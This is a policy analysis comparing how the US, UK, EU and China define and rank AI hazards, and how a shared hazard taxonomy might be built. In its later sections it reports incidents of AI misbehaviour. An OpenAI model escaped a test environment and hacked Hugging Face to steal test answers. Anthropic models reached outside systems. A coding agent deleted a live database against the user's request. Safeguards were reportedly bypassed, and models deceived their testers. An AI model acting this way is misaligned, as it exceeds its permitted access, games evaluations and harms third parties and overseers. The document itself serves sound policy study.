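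Apart from how they treat weapons, definitions of loss of control also differ in how much they include. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate risks. Britain's 2023 discussion paper also counted a gradual handover of decisions. If an AI system had sorted a hospital's emergency patients for ten years, and nobody on duty had ever done the sorting by hand, that would be a loss of control under the British paper. It would fit the EU's definition less well, because the staff could still turn the system off at any time.

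The incidents of summer 2026 raise a similar question at the sudden end. The World Internet Conference's report cites them as evidence for its catastrophic category and separates them into two kinds in a footnote. OpenAI's model got around its controls and affected real infrastructure. In Anthropic's tests, badly configured test environments let the models reach outside systems. The second kind is partly an ordinary human mistake, because the models didn't have to escape from anything. Under the EU's definition, a regulator could argue that Anthropic had lost the ability to "reliably direct" its models, since they attacked organisations nobody had meant them to attack. The company could reply that its staff had connected the models to the internet and could disconnect them. Under the American benchmark, both kinds of incident would count as signs of hacking skill.

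### Safety, security and *anquan*

*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and translators differ on which to use. Siddiqui and colleagues cite TC260's 2024 rules for chatbots as the "Basic Safety Requirements", while Zeng and colleagues cite the same document as the "Basic Security Requirements". An English reader could take them for two documents, one about harm to users and the other about hackers.

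Translation into Chinese can also lose distinctions. A translator could use the same word for "safety" and "security" in the old and new names of Britain's AI Security Institute, and a reader in Beijing would then miss the change that worried its critics. The American shift from "AI safety" to "AI security" would be just as hard to convey.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words sit near "safety" in official texts of 2023 to 2025 from the EU, the United States and China. They moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which words appeared together. Then they calculated a score called normalised pointwise mutual information for each pair of words *x* and *y*:

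NPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / ( *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*) ) ] ÷ [ −ln *p*(*x*, *y*) ]

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both words. The part inside the first logarithm compares how often the words occur together with how often they would by chance. The division keeps the score between −1, for words that never occur together, and 1, for words that always do. A score of 0 means the words occur together as often as chance would predict.

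| Texts | Words closest to "safety" or *anquan*, with scores |
|---|---|
| EU | health (0.517), security (0.319), trustworthy AI (0.270) |
| US | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342), risk mitigation (0.225) |
| China | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226), rights and interests (0.225) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China use the same vocabulary for "ontologically distinct objects". In their account, the EU regulates AI as a product that inspectors can certify, the United States as a system that engineers can improve, and China as part of the social order.

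The scores don't support such a strong conclusion. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* is only 0.017 closer to "stability" than to "rights and interests". Guo and Zhang had also predicted that "society" would be one of its neighbours, but it isn't in the top five. The high score for "health" in the EU texts may come from the AI Act's repeated use of the stock phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights". The American texts include Biden's revoked order.

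Another of their measures is more persuasive. It scores a word highly if it is connected to other well-connected words, which helps show what the rules are built around. In the Chinese texts the leading terms are generated content, labelling and content in general. In the EU texts they are conformity assessment, the check on a product before sale, and notified bodies, the outside organisations that carry out some of those checks. This matches the legal texts, in which China's duties concern what a service produces and most of the EU's concern paperwork and testing for a product.

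### Manipulation, content and bias

"Content safety" has a narrower meaning in the West than "content security" has in China. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, relate the Western term to the work of trust and safety teams, who protect users of online platforms from harmful people, behaviour and material. The Chinese aim is to keep out illegal or politically harmful material, including material that users might want.

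The Chinese category is also wide enough to include weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues found that CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, had filed hazardous chemicals under content security, alongside gambling and pornography. American and British testers would file a question about nerve gas under weapons. A content test checks whether the model gives a forbidden answer, so a model that refuses will pass. American and British tests measure how much further somebody could get with the model than with an ordinary internet search. A model whose refusals are easy to get around could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

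The World Internet Conference's report describes a deepfake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election that falsely announced that one of the candidates, Catherine Connolly, had withdrawn. Chinese rules would require a label on such a video and treat it as false information. The EU also requires labels on deepfakes, and the code's description of harmful manipulation mentions damage to democratic processes. Governments disagree little about this kind of deception, even if they use different names for it.

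The lists soon disagree if the facts change. Suppose an AI service writes personal messages to the people of a city, urging them to protest against the closure of their hospital, and everything in the messages is true. In China the provider would have to put the service through filing because it can mobilise people, and could get into trouble for the messages. The EU's code is about the "strategic distortion" of beliefs, so it probably doesn't cover accurate and open campaigning. The federal documents in the American rows don't deal with such campaigning. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) observes that China classifies AI services mainly by their capacity to shape political discourse, and the EU by the harm they could do to people's rights.

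The lists conflict most sharply over chatbots that give the Chinese Communist Party's account of disputed events. CAISI counted such answers as faults in DeepSeek's models, but the same answers could pass under the Chinese standard, which favours "mainstream perception". Both tests would fit under a shared heading such as "political manipulation", although a developer that improved its score on one would lower it on the other.

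"Bias" is ambiguous in the same way. In the EU's code and the Chinese standard it means unequal treatment of groups of people, while in Trump's 2025 ban on certain federal purchases, "ideological biases" means political slant. Even the shared meaning varies by country. Siddiqui and colleagues found that documents from both the United States and China discuss ethnicity, sex and religion, but the Chinese developer Baichuan acknowledged that its models might not account for biases that matter outside China. China's standard also covers discrimination by region and occupation, which a benchmark written for American users might well leave out.

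Two governments can address related hazards without noticing, as the example of persuasion shows. Siddiqui and colleagues found little discussion in China of persuasion as a dangerous capability of models, although it was a common worry among American developers. Yet since 2022 China had required companies to file algorithms that could mobilise the public, under rules that also prohibit manipulating opinion. American developers were asking how persuasive a model is, while Chinese regulators were asking who might use a service to persuade the public, and of what.

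### Hazards on only one list

Zeng and colleagues found a few categories that only one government mentioned in 2024. Some of these have since spread or moved:

- **Exploiting people's vulnerabilities** was specific to the EU, whose AI Act bans systems that take advantage of someone's age, disability or economic situation. China's 2026 measures on AI companions now prohibit manipulation of users and give children and the elderly extra protection.
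- **Harm to workers** was specific to the United States. Biden's order warned against AI that undermines workers' rights, worsens jobs, increases surveillance or disrupts employment, and no company policy in the study covered any of this. The subject disappeared from the American list when Trump revoked the order, while China's framework added lost jobs in 2025.
- **Disrupting social order** was specific to China, and it still is. Among the companies, only the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Baidu had policies on it.

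The American list dropped workers and the Chinese list added them, but new evidence about jobs had little to do with this, because the American change came with a new president. Such evidence has since appeared. The World Internet Conference's report cites a Bank of Korea study that found employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of the lost jobs. The bank could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring.

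Every subject in the UK AI Security Institute's trends report appears on at least one of the other lists. This includes emotional reliance on chatbots, where China has gone further than the UK by making rules. The EU's code has the most unusual entries, such as concentration of power and animal welfare, but these are examples for companies to consider, and companies have no duty to test for them.

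Most of the other hazards that appear on only one list concern the interests of one state. Only China tests chatbots for harm to the national image or support for overthrowing socialism, and only its framework describes foreign export controls as an AI risk. Only the United States tests foreign models for another government's propaganda. In the last two cases, each country lists the other's conduct as a hazard.

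## Why do the priorities differ?

Most of the evidence from decades of research on older dangers, such as pesticides, food additives and dirty air, goes against the idea that Europeans are cautious and Americans take chances. This weakens national character as an explanation for why their AI priorities differ, though the research did not test the claim that the Chinese Communist Party wants control.

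### What studies of older risks found

*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Jonathan Wiener, Michael Rogers, James Hammitt and Peter Sand, is the broadest test of whether Europe is more cautious than the United States. It compares the two in depth on about a dozen dangers. It also scores how strictly each regulated a random sample of 100 risks, drawn from a list of nearly 3,000, between 1970 and 2004. The scores were roughly level, with a slight drift towards more caution in Europe, and the editors found no general rule that Europe is more cautious. Europe had been stricter about genetically modified food and hormones in beef, and the United States about fine particles in the air and blood donors who might carry mad cow disease.

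In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), David Vogel finds more of a trend. American rules on health and the environment were generally stricter than European ones until about 1990, and European rules have often been stricter since. Vogel studied prominent controversies, though, whereas a random sample includes many risks that nobody argued about. His explanation, which is more useful here than the trend, is that the shift came from public alarm, the preferences of the people in power and the way officials weigh evidence. All of these can change within a few years, so a scandal or an election can change which of two countries is stricter.

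Sheila Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* (2005) examines how officials weigh evidence by comparing biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain and Germany. Jasanoff uses the term "civic epistemology" for the habits by which a public decides which expert claims to believe. Americans tend to trust formal analysis, preferably numerical, that opponents have had a chance to attack. The British tend to put more trust in experienced people with a record of public service, and Germans in committees that represent every relevant interest. These different habits need not produce different rules. *Controlling Chemicals* (1985), by Brickman, Jasanoff and Ilgen, compared chemical regulation in four countries and found that procedures differed far more than decisions.

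Some of this carries over to AI. None of the four governments is the most cautious about every risk. China is strictest about political content and artificial companions, and the EU about manipulation, but the US forced a frontier model off the market in June 2026. American policy also swung between 2023 and 2025, as Vogel would expect after an election. The habits Jasanoff describes are recognisable too. Britain, for example, set up an institute of specialists whose directors write to the prime minister. The NSA's secret benchmark is an odd fit, because outsiders can't challenge its numbers. The lawsuit over the testing framework is a typically American response to that secrecy.

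The older studies are a poorer guide in other ways. They cover slow-moving dangers in democracies that weren't competing to dominate the technology in question and, as with beef hormones, didn't usually see the industry as a military asset. None of the studies includes China.

Five explanations for the AI lists are worth testing.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Shocks | Lists change soon after an alarming event, towards the hazard that the event revealed |
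| Who writes the list | Bodies within one country produce different lists, and a list changes when another body takes over |
| Political values and type of regime | Lists stay stable as long as the regime does, and the three democracies look alike |
| Position in the industry | Governments go easy on leading developers at home, and protect the publishing of model weights if their own companies depend on it |
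| Signalling to rivals and allies | Public documents change to suit a foreign audience, while binding rules and private worries don't |

All four governments faced the same shock in the spring of 2026, which makes it possible to compare their responses.

### The Mythos episode

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. One flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash machines over a network. The model found it in a batch of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser's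 JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced working attack code 181 times, while the older model Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

Two other findings mattered more to governments. First, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a remote machine, and had a complete, working one the next morning. Second, Anthropic hadn't trained the model to do this. The skill came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, so any developer making similar progress could end up with a similar model. Anthropic has commercial reasons to advertise its model's power, but the tests at Britain's AISI broadly supported its account.

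Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to the model so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. By then, finding flaws was easier than fixing them. Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards.

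On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned Wall Street leaders to the Treasury to make sure that banks were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). One of Trump's economic advisers suggested a licensing scheme like the one for new medicines. The idea was dropped, and on 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary reviews.

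Ten days later the government took a much harder line. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of the newer Mythos 5 with safeguards against misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict foreign access to sensitive goods, to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To ensure it complied, the company shut off both models for all customers.

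Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the grounds for the directive. As the company understood it, officials had learned that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor, and other public models could find them too. The government's letter gave no details, so this account comes only from the company. Access returned on 30 June after an agreement. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, compares the affair to a "pickup game" in which government and industry invented the rules as they played.

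### Did Mythos change the lists?

All four governments did more about hacking after April than before, but cyberattacks were already on all four lists.

| Government | Before 7 April 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US | CAISI tested for hacking along with biological and chemical dangers | A hacking benchmark as the only threshold (June), then the ban on foreign access |
| UK | AISI had tested hacking since 2023 | Ministers' letter to businesses (April), more money for testing and defence |
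| EU | Cyber offence was one of four compulsory risks in the code | An action plan on cybersecurity and AI (July), tests by its cybersecurity agency |
| China | State researchers had tested coding models for attack code | A separate section on cyberattacks in Framework 3.0 (September) |

The evidence that a particular event shaped priorities is strongest for the United States. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the order to Mythos, and the timing is consistent with that. But Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* reports that dangers to the payment system had also alarmed the Treasury secretary before Mythos added to the pressure. The 2025 action plan had already put cyberattacks and weapons side by side, so Mythos best explains why the June 2026 order kept cyberattacks and left out weapons.

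Observers disagree about how large the change was. CSIS thinks concern about Mythos changed the administration's approach very little, since the main developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) describes a small but meaningful shift, because the White House now accepted that government has a part to play in security. CSIS is right that the burden on companies hardly changed, but officials were now looking for a different hazard, and ten days later their willingness to act on it changed too.

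In Britain, the Mythos announcement affected who was warned about AI more than which hazards were on the list. Eight days after it, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, told business leaders that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model it had assessed. A week later the communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services about the same evaluation, calling the model "incrementally more capable". AISI had already revised its estimate of the trend by February, so Mythos mainly gave ministers a reason to pass the news on.

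The EU's first problem was getting access to the model. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, citing short notice. A Commission spokesman replied that Brussels would obtain access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, promises a European capacity to evaluate models and a blueprint for giving European organisations access to them, including contingency measures in case a company or "a third-country authority" withdraws access. Washington had withdrawn access less than four weeks earlier. By September ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

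China's case is the hardest to judge. In June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said that China needed its own system, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026). He had a commercial interest in saying so, because he was selling such a system. Framework 3.0, which warns about automated hacking, followed in September, but TC260 publishes a new version every September. In an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng dates the advance in AI ability that prompted the new version to the end of 2025, months before Mythos. Mythos probably strengthened the passage on hacking, but the document doesn't prove it.

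The agents that broke out of their tests that summer had a similar effect on the priority governments gave to loss of control. Trump's request for a safety pact, the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and TC260's note on models that deceive their testers all came within about three months. By then, Britain, China and the EU had listed loss of control as a hazard for at least a year, while the US had dropped it and was now returning to it.

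Shocks therefore explain the timing well, and which hazard gets the money, but they did not put a new hazard on any of the four lists. Responding to a shock can also leave other dangers neglected. Hersman warns that measures designed for cyber threats won't suit the next danger. Weak systems, such as a hospital's ten-year-old software, are exposed whichever model an attacker uses. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), concentrating on keeping models from bad actors could draw money and attention away from repairing such systems.

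### Who writes the list

The shock was the same everywhere, so it can't explain why governments responded differently. The most useful explanation is bureaucratic, because a government's list depends on which group it consults. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), AI involves communities that think about risk in very different ways. Economic officials look at productivity, national security officials at strategic stability, and civil society groups at accountability, jobs and civil rights.

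The explanation easily passes the best test, which is to compare bodies within one country, where the regime and the culture are the same. In China the internet regulator's standard for chatbots covers content, while the industry ministry made phone manufacturers test for fraud. In Britain the Cabinet Office scores emergencies and AISI measures capabilities. EU legislators borrowed from product-safety law for their rules on uses, while the outside experts who wrote the code for models chose a list much more like AISI's.

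It also helps explain the details of the American order. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports a clash over authority in which Bessent complained that a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. The order then put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws, and CSIS notes that departments with much more cyber expertise got consulting roles. If the health department had led the response, the order might well have mentioned pathogens.

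But governments choose the responsible body, often with a particular harm in mind. Beijing presumably put its internet regulator in charge of chatbots because it saw them as a new kind of media, and the White House gave the benchmark to the NSA because it was worried about hacking. A list can also change while its author stays the same, as when Peter Kyle dropped bias from AISI's work but kept the institute. The choice of institution explains why a list's priorities last better than it explains how they were first set.

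### Political values and the type of regime

Values explain the priorities unique to one government. China tests chatbots for support for overthrowing socialism because it is a one-party state, and the EU focuses on rights because its Charter of Fundamental Rights binds its own legislators.

Political systems explain much less of the other differences in priorities. Biden's list of dangers was closer to Britain's than to Trump's, although the US constitution did not change between the two presidencies. China's list has grown under the same leader from content to include AI companions, phones and agents. Discrimination does not separate the three democracies from China either, since the Chinese standard requires companies to test for it and no US federal rule for frontier models does.

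### Where the developers are

Industry pressure on the White House was visible in May 2026. The White House had invited the heads of the leading companies to watch Trump sign the order on the 21st, but cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had called Trump that morning to pass on the industry's worry that voluntary reviews would turn into licensing. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. When he signed the order twelve days later, the period for government access had fallen from 90 days to 30.

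The hacking benchmark was in both the leaked draft and the final text. The companies' influence weakened what the government asked of them but did not change the hazard it was looking for.

China follows the same pattern. Its checks apply to services for the Chinese public, and companies remain free to publish model weights, which is how Chinese developers win users abroad. Version 3.0 of the framework sets out prohibited uses of open models, but it is not binding.

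Countries without the leading developers have a different fear, that of losing access to frontier models. The Commission complains in its action plan that these models come mainly from outside the EU and that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often decide who can use them. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates a similar complaint about Project Glasswing from Chinese analysts at the consulting firm IDC. Chinese hospitals, banks and power companies run much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws, but the project excluded Chinese security firms, which had to look for the flaws themselves.

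California is the main exception, since it passed SB 53 even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there. The June ban is another, because it hurt a leading American AI company.

### Signalling to rivals and allies

SESEC describes China's framework as a neutral, adaptable tool that other countries could adopt, and a China Daily commentator presented version 2.0 as a step towards international norms. But officials' private fears suggest that the worries in the framework are not only for show. According to Bloomberg's sources, as summarised in TNW's *China champions open AI to the world*, Chinese officials feared that Mythos could become an offensive weapon, even as Beijing wanted a friendly mood before Xi's visit to the United States in September.

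Signalling between allies is harder to prove, but the timing is suggestive. Trump revoked Biden's order, which included provisions on discrimination, in January 2025. Britain removed bias from AISI's work in February, and in March the drafters of the EU's code took discrimination off the compulsory list. Britain and the EU both had reasons to avoid a quarrel with the US that winter. But both gave other reasons for the changes, and the EU kept discrimination in its rules on hiring, so the sequence may be a coincidence.

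Signalling doesn't explain the American framework of August 2026, because the White House kept the text private. A government has to publish its list of hazards to impress foreigners with it.

### Why the lists moved closer

The convergence began before Anthropic announced Mythos. The EU's code had its four compulsory risks by March 2025, and TC260 had strengthened its framework's treatment of weapons and loss of control by September 2025, almost seven months before the announcement.

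The earlier movement looks like borrowing. The EU's drafters cited "international approaches", and one of them also led the international review of AI safety. TC260 took its examples of misbehaving models from industry reports. Wiener has described US and European regulators borrowing from each other's rules in a similar way, and calls the result hybridisation.

Governments can borrow hazards from each other's lists only when the evidence makes sense to both sides. A test in which a model takes over a simulated network means much the same in Beijing as in London, whereas a test for damage to China's national image is useless to anyone else. The lists have therefore converged on what models can do, but still differ on what models should say. Shocks then pushed the shared hazards up all four lists at once. The duties on developers have converged much less, because they depend on which body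 writes them and how much its government wants to limit the burden on developers.

American policy fits this account poorly, because it moved away from the others on weapons while they were moving closer together. An election and a single alarming model caused the shift, as Vogel's work would suggest.

Biology will be the next test of whether governments act on shared evidence or wait for shocks. Hersman cites a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, though it measured knowledge, not the ability to make weapons. The Commission's action plan mentions biology as another area where misuse could endanger the public, but its first steps focus on hacking. If shared evidence is enough, Washington should add a biological threshold to its reviews before anyone uses a model in an attack, rather than afterwards.

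## What could a common hazard taxonomy look like?

Governments could use a common hazard taxonomy to compare test results, pool incident reports, and set thresholds that mean the same thing in every country. They can do little of this today. Britain's AISI and the Shanghai AI Lab, for example, reported their self-replication tests in forms that can't be compared. In its November 2026 report, the World Internet Conference notes that testers can reach different conclusions about the same model if they use different risk categories, benchmarks and attack exercises.

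Incident reporting is even less developed. That report examined how well 24 countries are prepared for frontier AI risks and found that only six had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

Thresholds depend on words such as "catastrophic", whose meanings vary widely. Under Britain's National Risk Register, an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, the word could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. California's law starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries. Two governments could both promise to stop any model that poses a "catastrophic" risk and mean tolls that differ by a factor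 of 20,000.

Countries could share a common taxonomy and still disagree about which hazard matters most. Most countries, for example, record deaths under the same International Classification of Diseases but spend their health budgets very differently.

### What the list would have to get right

A list that four governments could use for these purposes would have to meet at least six conditions.

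1. The boundaries must be clear enough that two officials who read the same report would file it in the same place. MIT's survey illustrates the difficulty. The experts put "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks" among the five most severe of 24 risks, but the definitions of both include weapons development and hacking. An expert who feared AI-assisted bioweapons could have raised both scores, so the ranking may count one danger twice.
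2. The list must cover ordinary harms as well as attacks and runaway models. A government that finds its main concern missing will keep its own list. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 review leaves out bias and privacy, and the World Internet Conference leaves out military uses.
3. Officials must be able to apply the criteria with what they can observe. "A model with harmful goals" fails this condition, because nobody can inspect a model's goals directly. "A model that kept working after its operator told it to stop" passes.
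4. The wording must describe what happened without judging it. "Unauthorised access to a network" is neutral, unlike the Chinese standard's "false and harmful information".
5. The definitions must survive translation. Describing behaviour helps more than looking for a better word. "People can no longer switch the system off" is much harder to misread than "loss of control".
6. There must be room for new hazards, and a rule for admitting them.

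Some of these conditions conflict. A list that covers more will have more borderline cases. Adding a category also distorts comparisons over time, because cases that officials used to file under "other" will move to the new heading, and a hazard will seem to have suddenly appeared. Medical statisticians have the same problem with diseases, so they number each version of their classification and work out how the old categories correspond to the new ones.

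### The candidates

Five existing schemes could serve as a starting point. Bengio and colleagues sort risks mainly by source into three groups: malicious use, which is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm; malfunctions, in which the system fails or behaves unexpectedly; and systemic risks, which come from widespread use and include lost jobs and weakened human autonomy. They warn that the groups can overlap and don't cover every risk. Their review has unusually broad backing, but its published list of countries and organisations that nominated advisers includes China, the EU and the UK, but not the United States.

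The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that researchers gathered from earlier lists, sorts risks in two ways. The first is by cause: whether a person or an AI system caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. The second is by subject, with seven domains such as misinformation, privacy and security, and "malicious actors & misuse". The 24 risks in the expert survey are the subdivisions of these domains.

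The World Internet Conference's report sorts hazards by impact into five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, failures in critical systems, slow effects on society and people's thinking, and catastrophic or existential risks. Although the report had foreign contributors, its writing group came entirely from institutions in Beijing.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its scheme is the shortest and is based mostly on what models can do. Its three domains are CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The EU code's four compulsory risks are these three plus manipulation, except that the Forum's third domain also includes AI that speeds up its own development. Every member's safety framework covers at least two of the three domains.

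The fifth candidate is the form for reporting AI incidents in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) wrote for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. They collected 88 possible questions from four existing schemes, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Officials from the European Commission and the US standards institute NIST were among the chairs of the expert group behind the work, but China is not a member of the OECD.

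### One break-in, many categories

The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is a useful test case because it fits many categories. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of an unreleased model and had turned its safeguards off. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the model escaped its closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test answers. Willison connects the test with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that academic researchers made from real software flaws. Nobody had told the model to attack Hugging Face, and Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*, reported that the models acted autonomously.

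The order in which people learned the facts matters for classification. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent used. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible, and *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026) reported the admission a few hours later. For five days, a reader of the first notice could reasonably have suspected a criminal gang or a careless security researcher, although the break-in itself was the same on both dates.

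The table shows where the incident belongs in each scheme, given what people knew after 21 July.

| Scheme | Sorts mainly by | Where the incident belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Source | Malfunction |
| MIT, by cause | Source | Brought about by AI, before release; intent unclear |
| MIT, by domain | Subject | At least five of the 24 risks, in three domains |
| Frontier Model Forum | Capability | Autonomous behaviour, with evidence about cyber threats |
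| World Internet Conference | Impact | Catastrophic and existential risks |
| Perset and colleagues | Harm, severity and the role of AI | Harm to property, with the AI as direct cause and probably human error too |

Bengio and colleagues discuss cyberattacks under malicious use, so an official using their scheme on 16 July would probably have put the case there. Five days later, the official would have had to move it to malfunctions, because nobody at OpenAI wanted to harm Hugging Face.

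Malfunctions have two subdivisions, and neither fits the break-in well. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Willison's account gives no sign that OpenAI was unable to switch the model off. The other subdivision is "reliability challenges", where the usual examples are invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. It would group a break-in at another company with a chatbot's wrong answers. The EU defines loss of control more broadly, so the break-in could count as loss of control under its definition.

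Bengio and colleagues finished collecting evidence before December 2025, so they did not consider this case. They described "reward hacking", in which a model finds a shortcut to a good score without doing what its developers wanted, but they treated it as something that makes dangerous abilities harder to detect, whereas at Hugging Face the shortcut itself was the dangerous act.

MIT's list by domain has the most categories that could fit the break-in. Its definitions of "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" both fit. "Multi-agent risks" fits because the agents had shared notes and divided up the work. "AI security vulnerabilities and attacks" covers unauthorised access through flaws in AI systems and software. "Cyberattacks, weapon development, and mass harm" belongs to the domain of malicious actors, and no malicious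 actor was involved, so an official who chose it because it mentions cyberattacks would be wrong about the cause.

The World Internet Conference's researchers cited the incident in their discussion of catastrophic risks, even though their scheme is supposed to sort by impact and the actual impact was a breach of some systems at one company. They classified the incident by what a more capable model might do in the same situation, which is a reasonable concern but different from the incident's impact. The names of their risk areas also mix criteria. "Misuse and criminal risks" refers to a source of harm and "catastrophic" to a degree of harm, so a gang that used AI to start a pandemic would belong in both.

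Perset and colleagues' form comes closest to describing the incident fully, because it allows several answers to most questions. Someone reporting the incident could mark the AI system as its direct cause and also mark operator error, which includes wrong configuration and inadequate monitoring. They could add that several AI systems interacted and that the model had the highest level of autonomy, with no person in the loop. But the form has no box for the type of event, so an analyst looking for every case in which AI broke into a network would have to search the written descriptions or look for reports marked with the principle of "digital security".

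### Which way of sorting suits which job

The schemes disagree because they sort by different links in the harm pathway. The next table applies four sorting principles to four cases: the Hugging Face incident, the hospital ransomware attack, the biased hiring program, and an incident from the World Internet Conference's report. In that incident, in July 2025, an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database, although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code.

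| Case | Source | Capability | Event | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital ransomware | Criminals | Hacking | Break-in, locked records | Cancelled operations, deaths |
| Hugging Face | The model, and weak containment at OpenAI | Hacking | Escape from a test, break-in | Breached systems at one company |
| Deleted database | The model, against the user's request | Nothing beyond ordinary programming | Destroyed data | Business losses |
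| Biased hiring program | Training data or design | Nothing beyond reading CVs | Unfair rankings | Discrimination |

A taxonomy organized by source would group the Hugging Face case with the deleted database, but one organized by capability or event would group it with the ransomware. A taxonomy organized by harm would separate the hospital case from both because people died.

Capability is the best basis for comparing tests because testers can measure it before anybody gets hurt, without knowing who will use the model or what for. A test of hacking skill would give warning of both the gang and the Hugging Face incident. But a list of dangerous capabilities can't be the whole taxonomy, because the harm in the last two rows of the table came from ordinary abilities in the wrong setting.

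To make two hacking tests under a shared heading comparable, testers would also have to record the conditions, including whether the model's safeguards were on. The World Internet Conference recommends separating a model's underlying harmful capabilities from the risk that remains with safeguards on. OpenAI tested with safeguards off, which suits a test of the worst a model can do. If one country tested with safeguards on and another with them off, their scores would differ even for identical models.

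Tests should also cover what a model does without being asked. Bengio and colleagues name three factors that a serious loss of control would require: the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that capability, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. The Hugging Face incident had weaker forms of all three, because the model could hack, did so on its own initiative and was in a test environment it could escape from. A benchmark like ExploitGym measures only capability, and it may do so inaccurately, since a model that steals the answers also scores well.

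Sorting by event works best for incident reports, because the event is usually the first thing the victim knows. On 16 July Hugging Face could say that somebody or something had broken into its systems, but it could not identify the source. Harm often takes much longer to establish, as it did with the deaths at American hospitals hit by ransomware.

Sorting by harm also leaves out near misses. If OpenAI had stopped the model as it left the test environment, no outsider would have been harmed, but the event would still have been worth reporting. Perset and colleagues cover such events by including "hazards", which they define as events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Their severity scale runs from "hazard" through "serious hazard", "incident" and "serious incident" to "disaster". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine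 reporting systems in other safety-critical industries, likewise treats the type of incident and how far the risk materialised as separate design choices.

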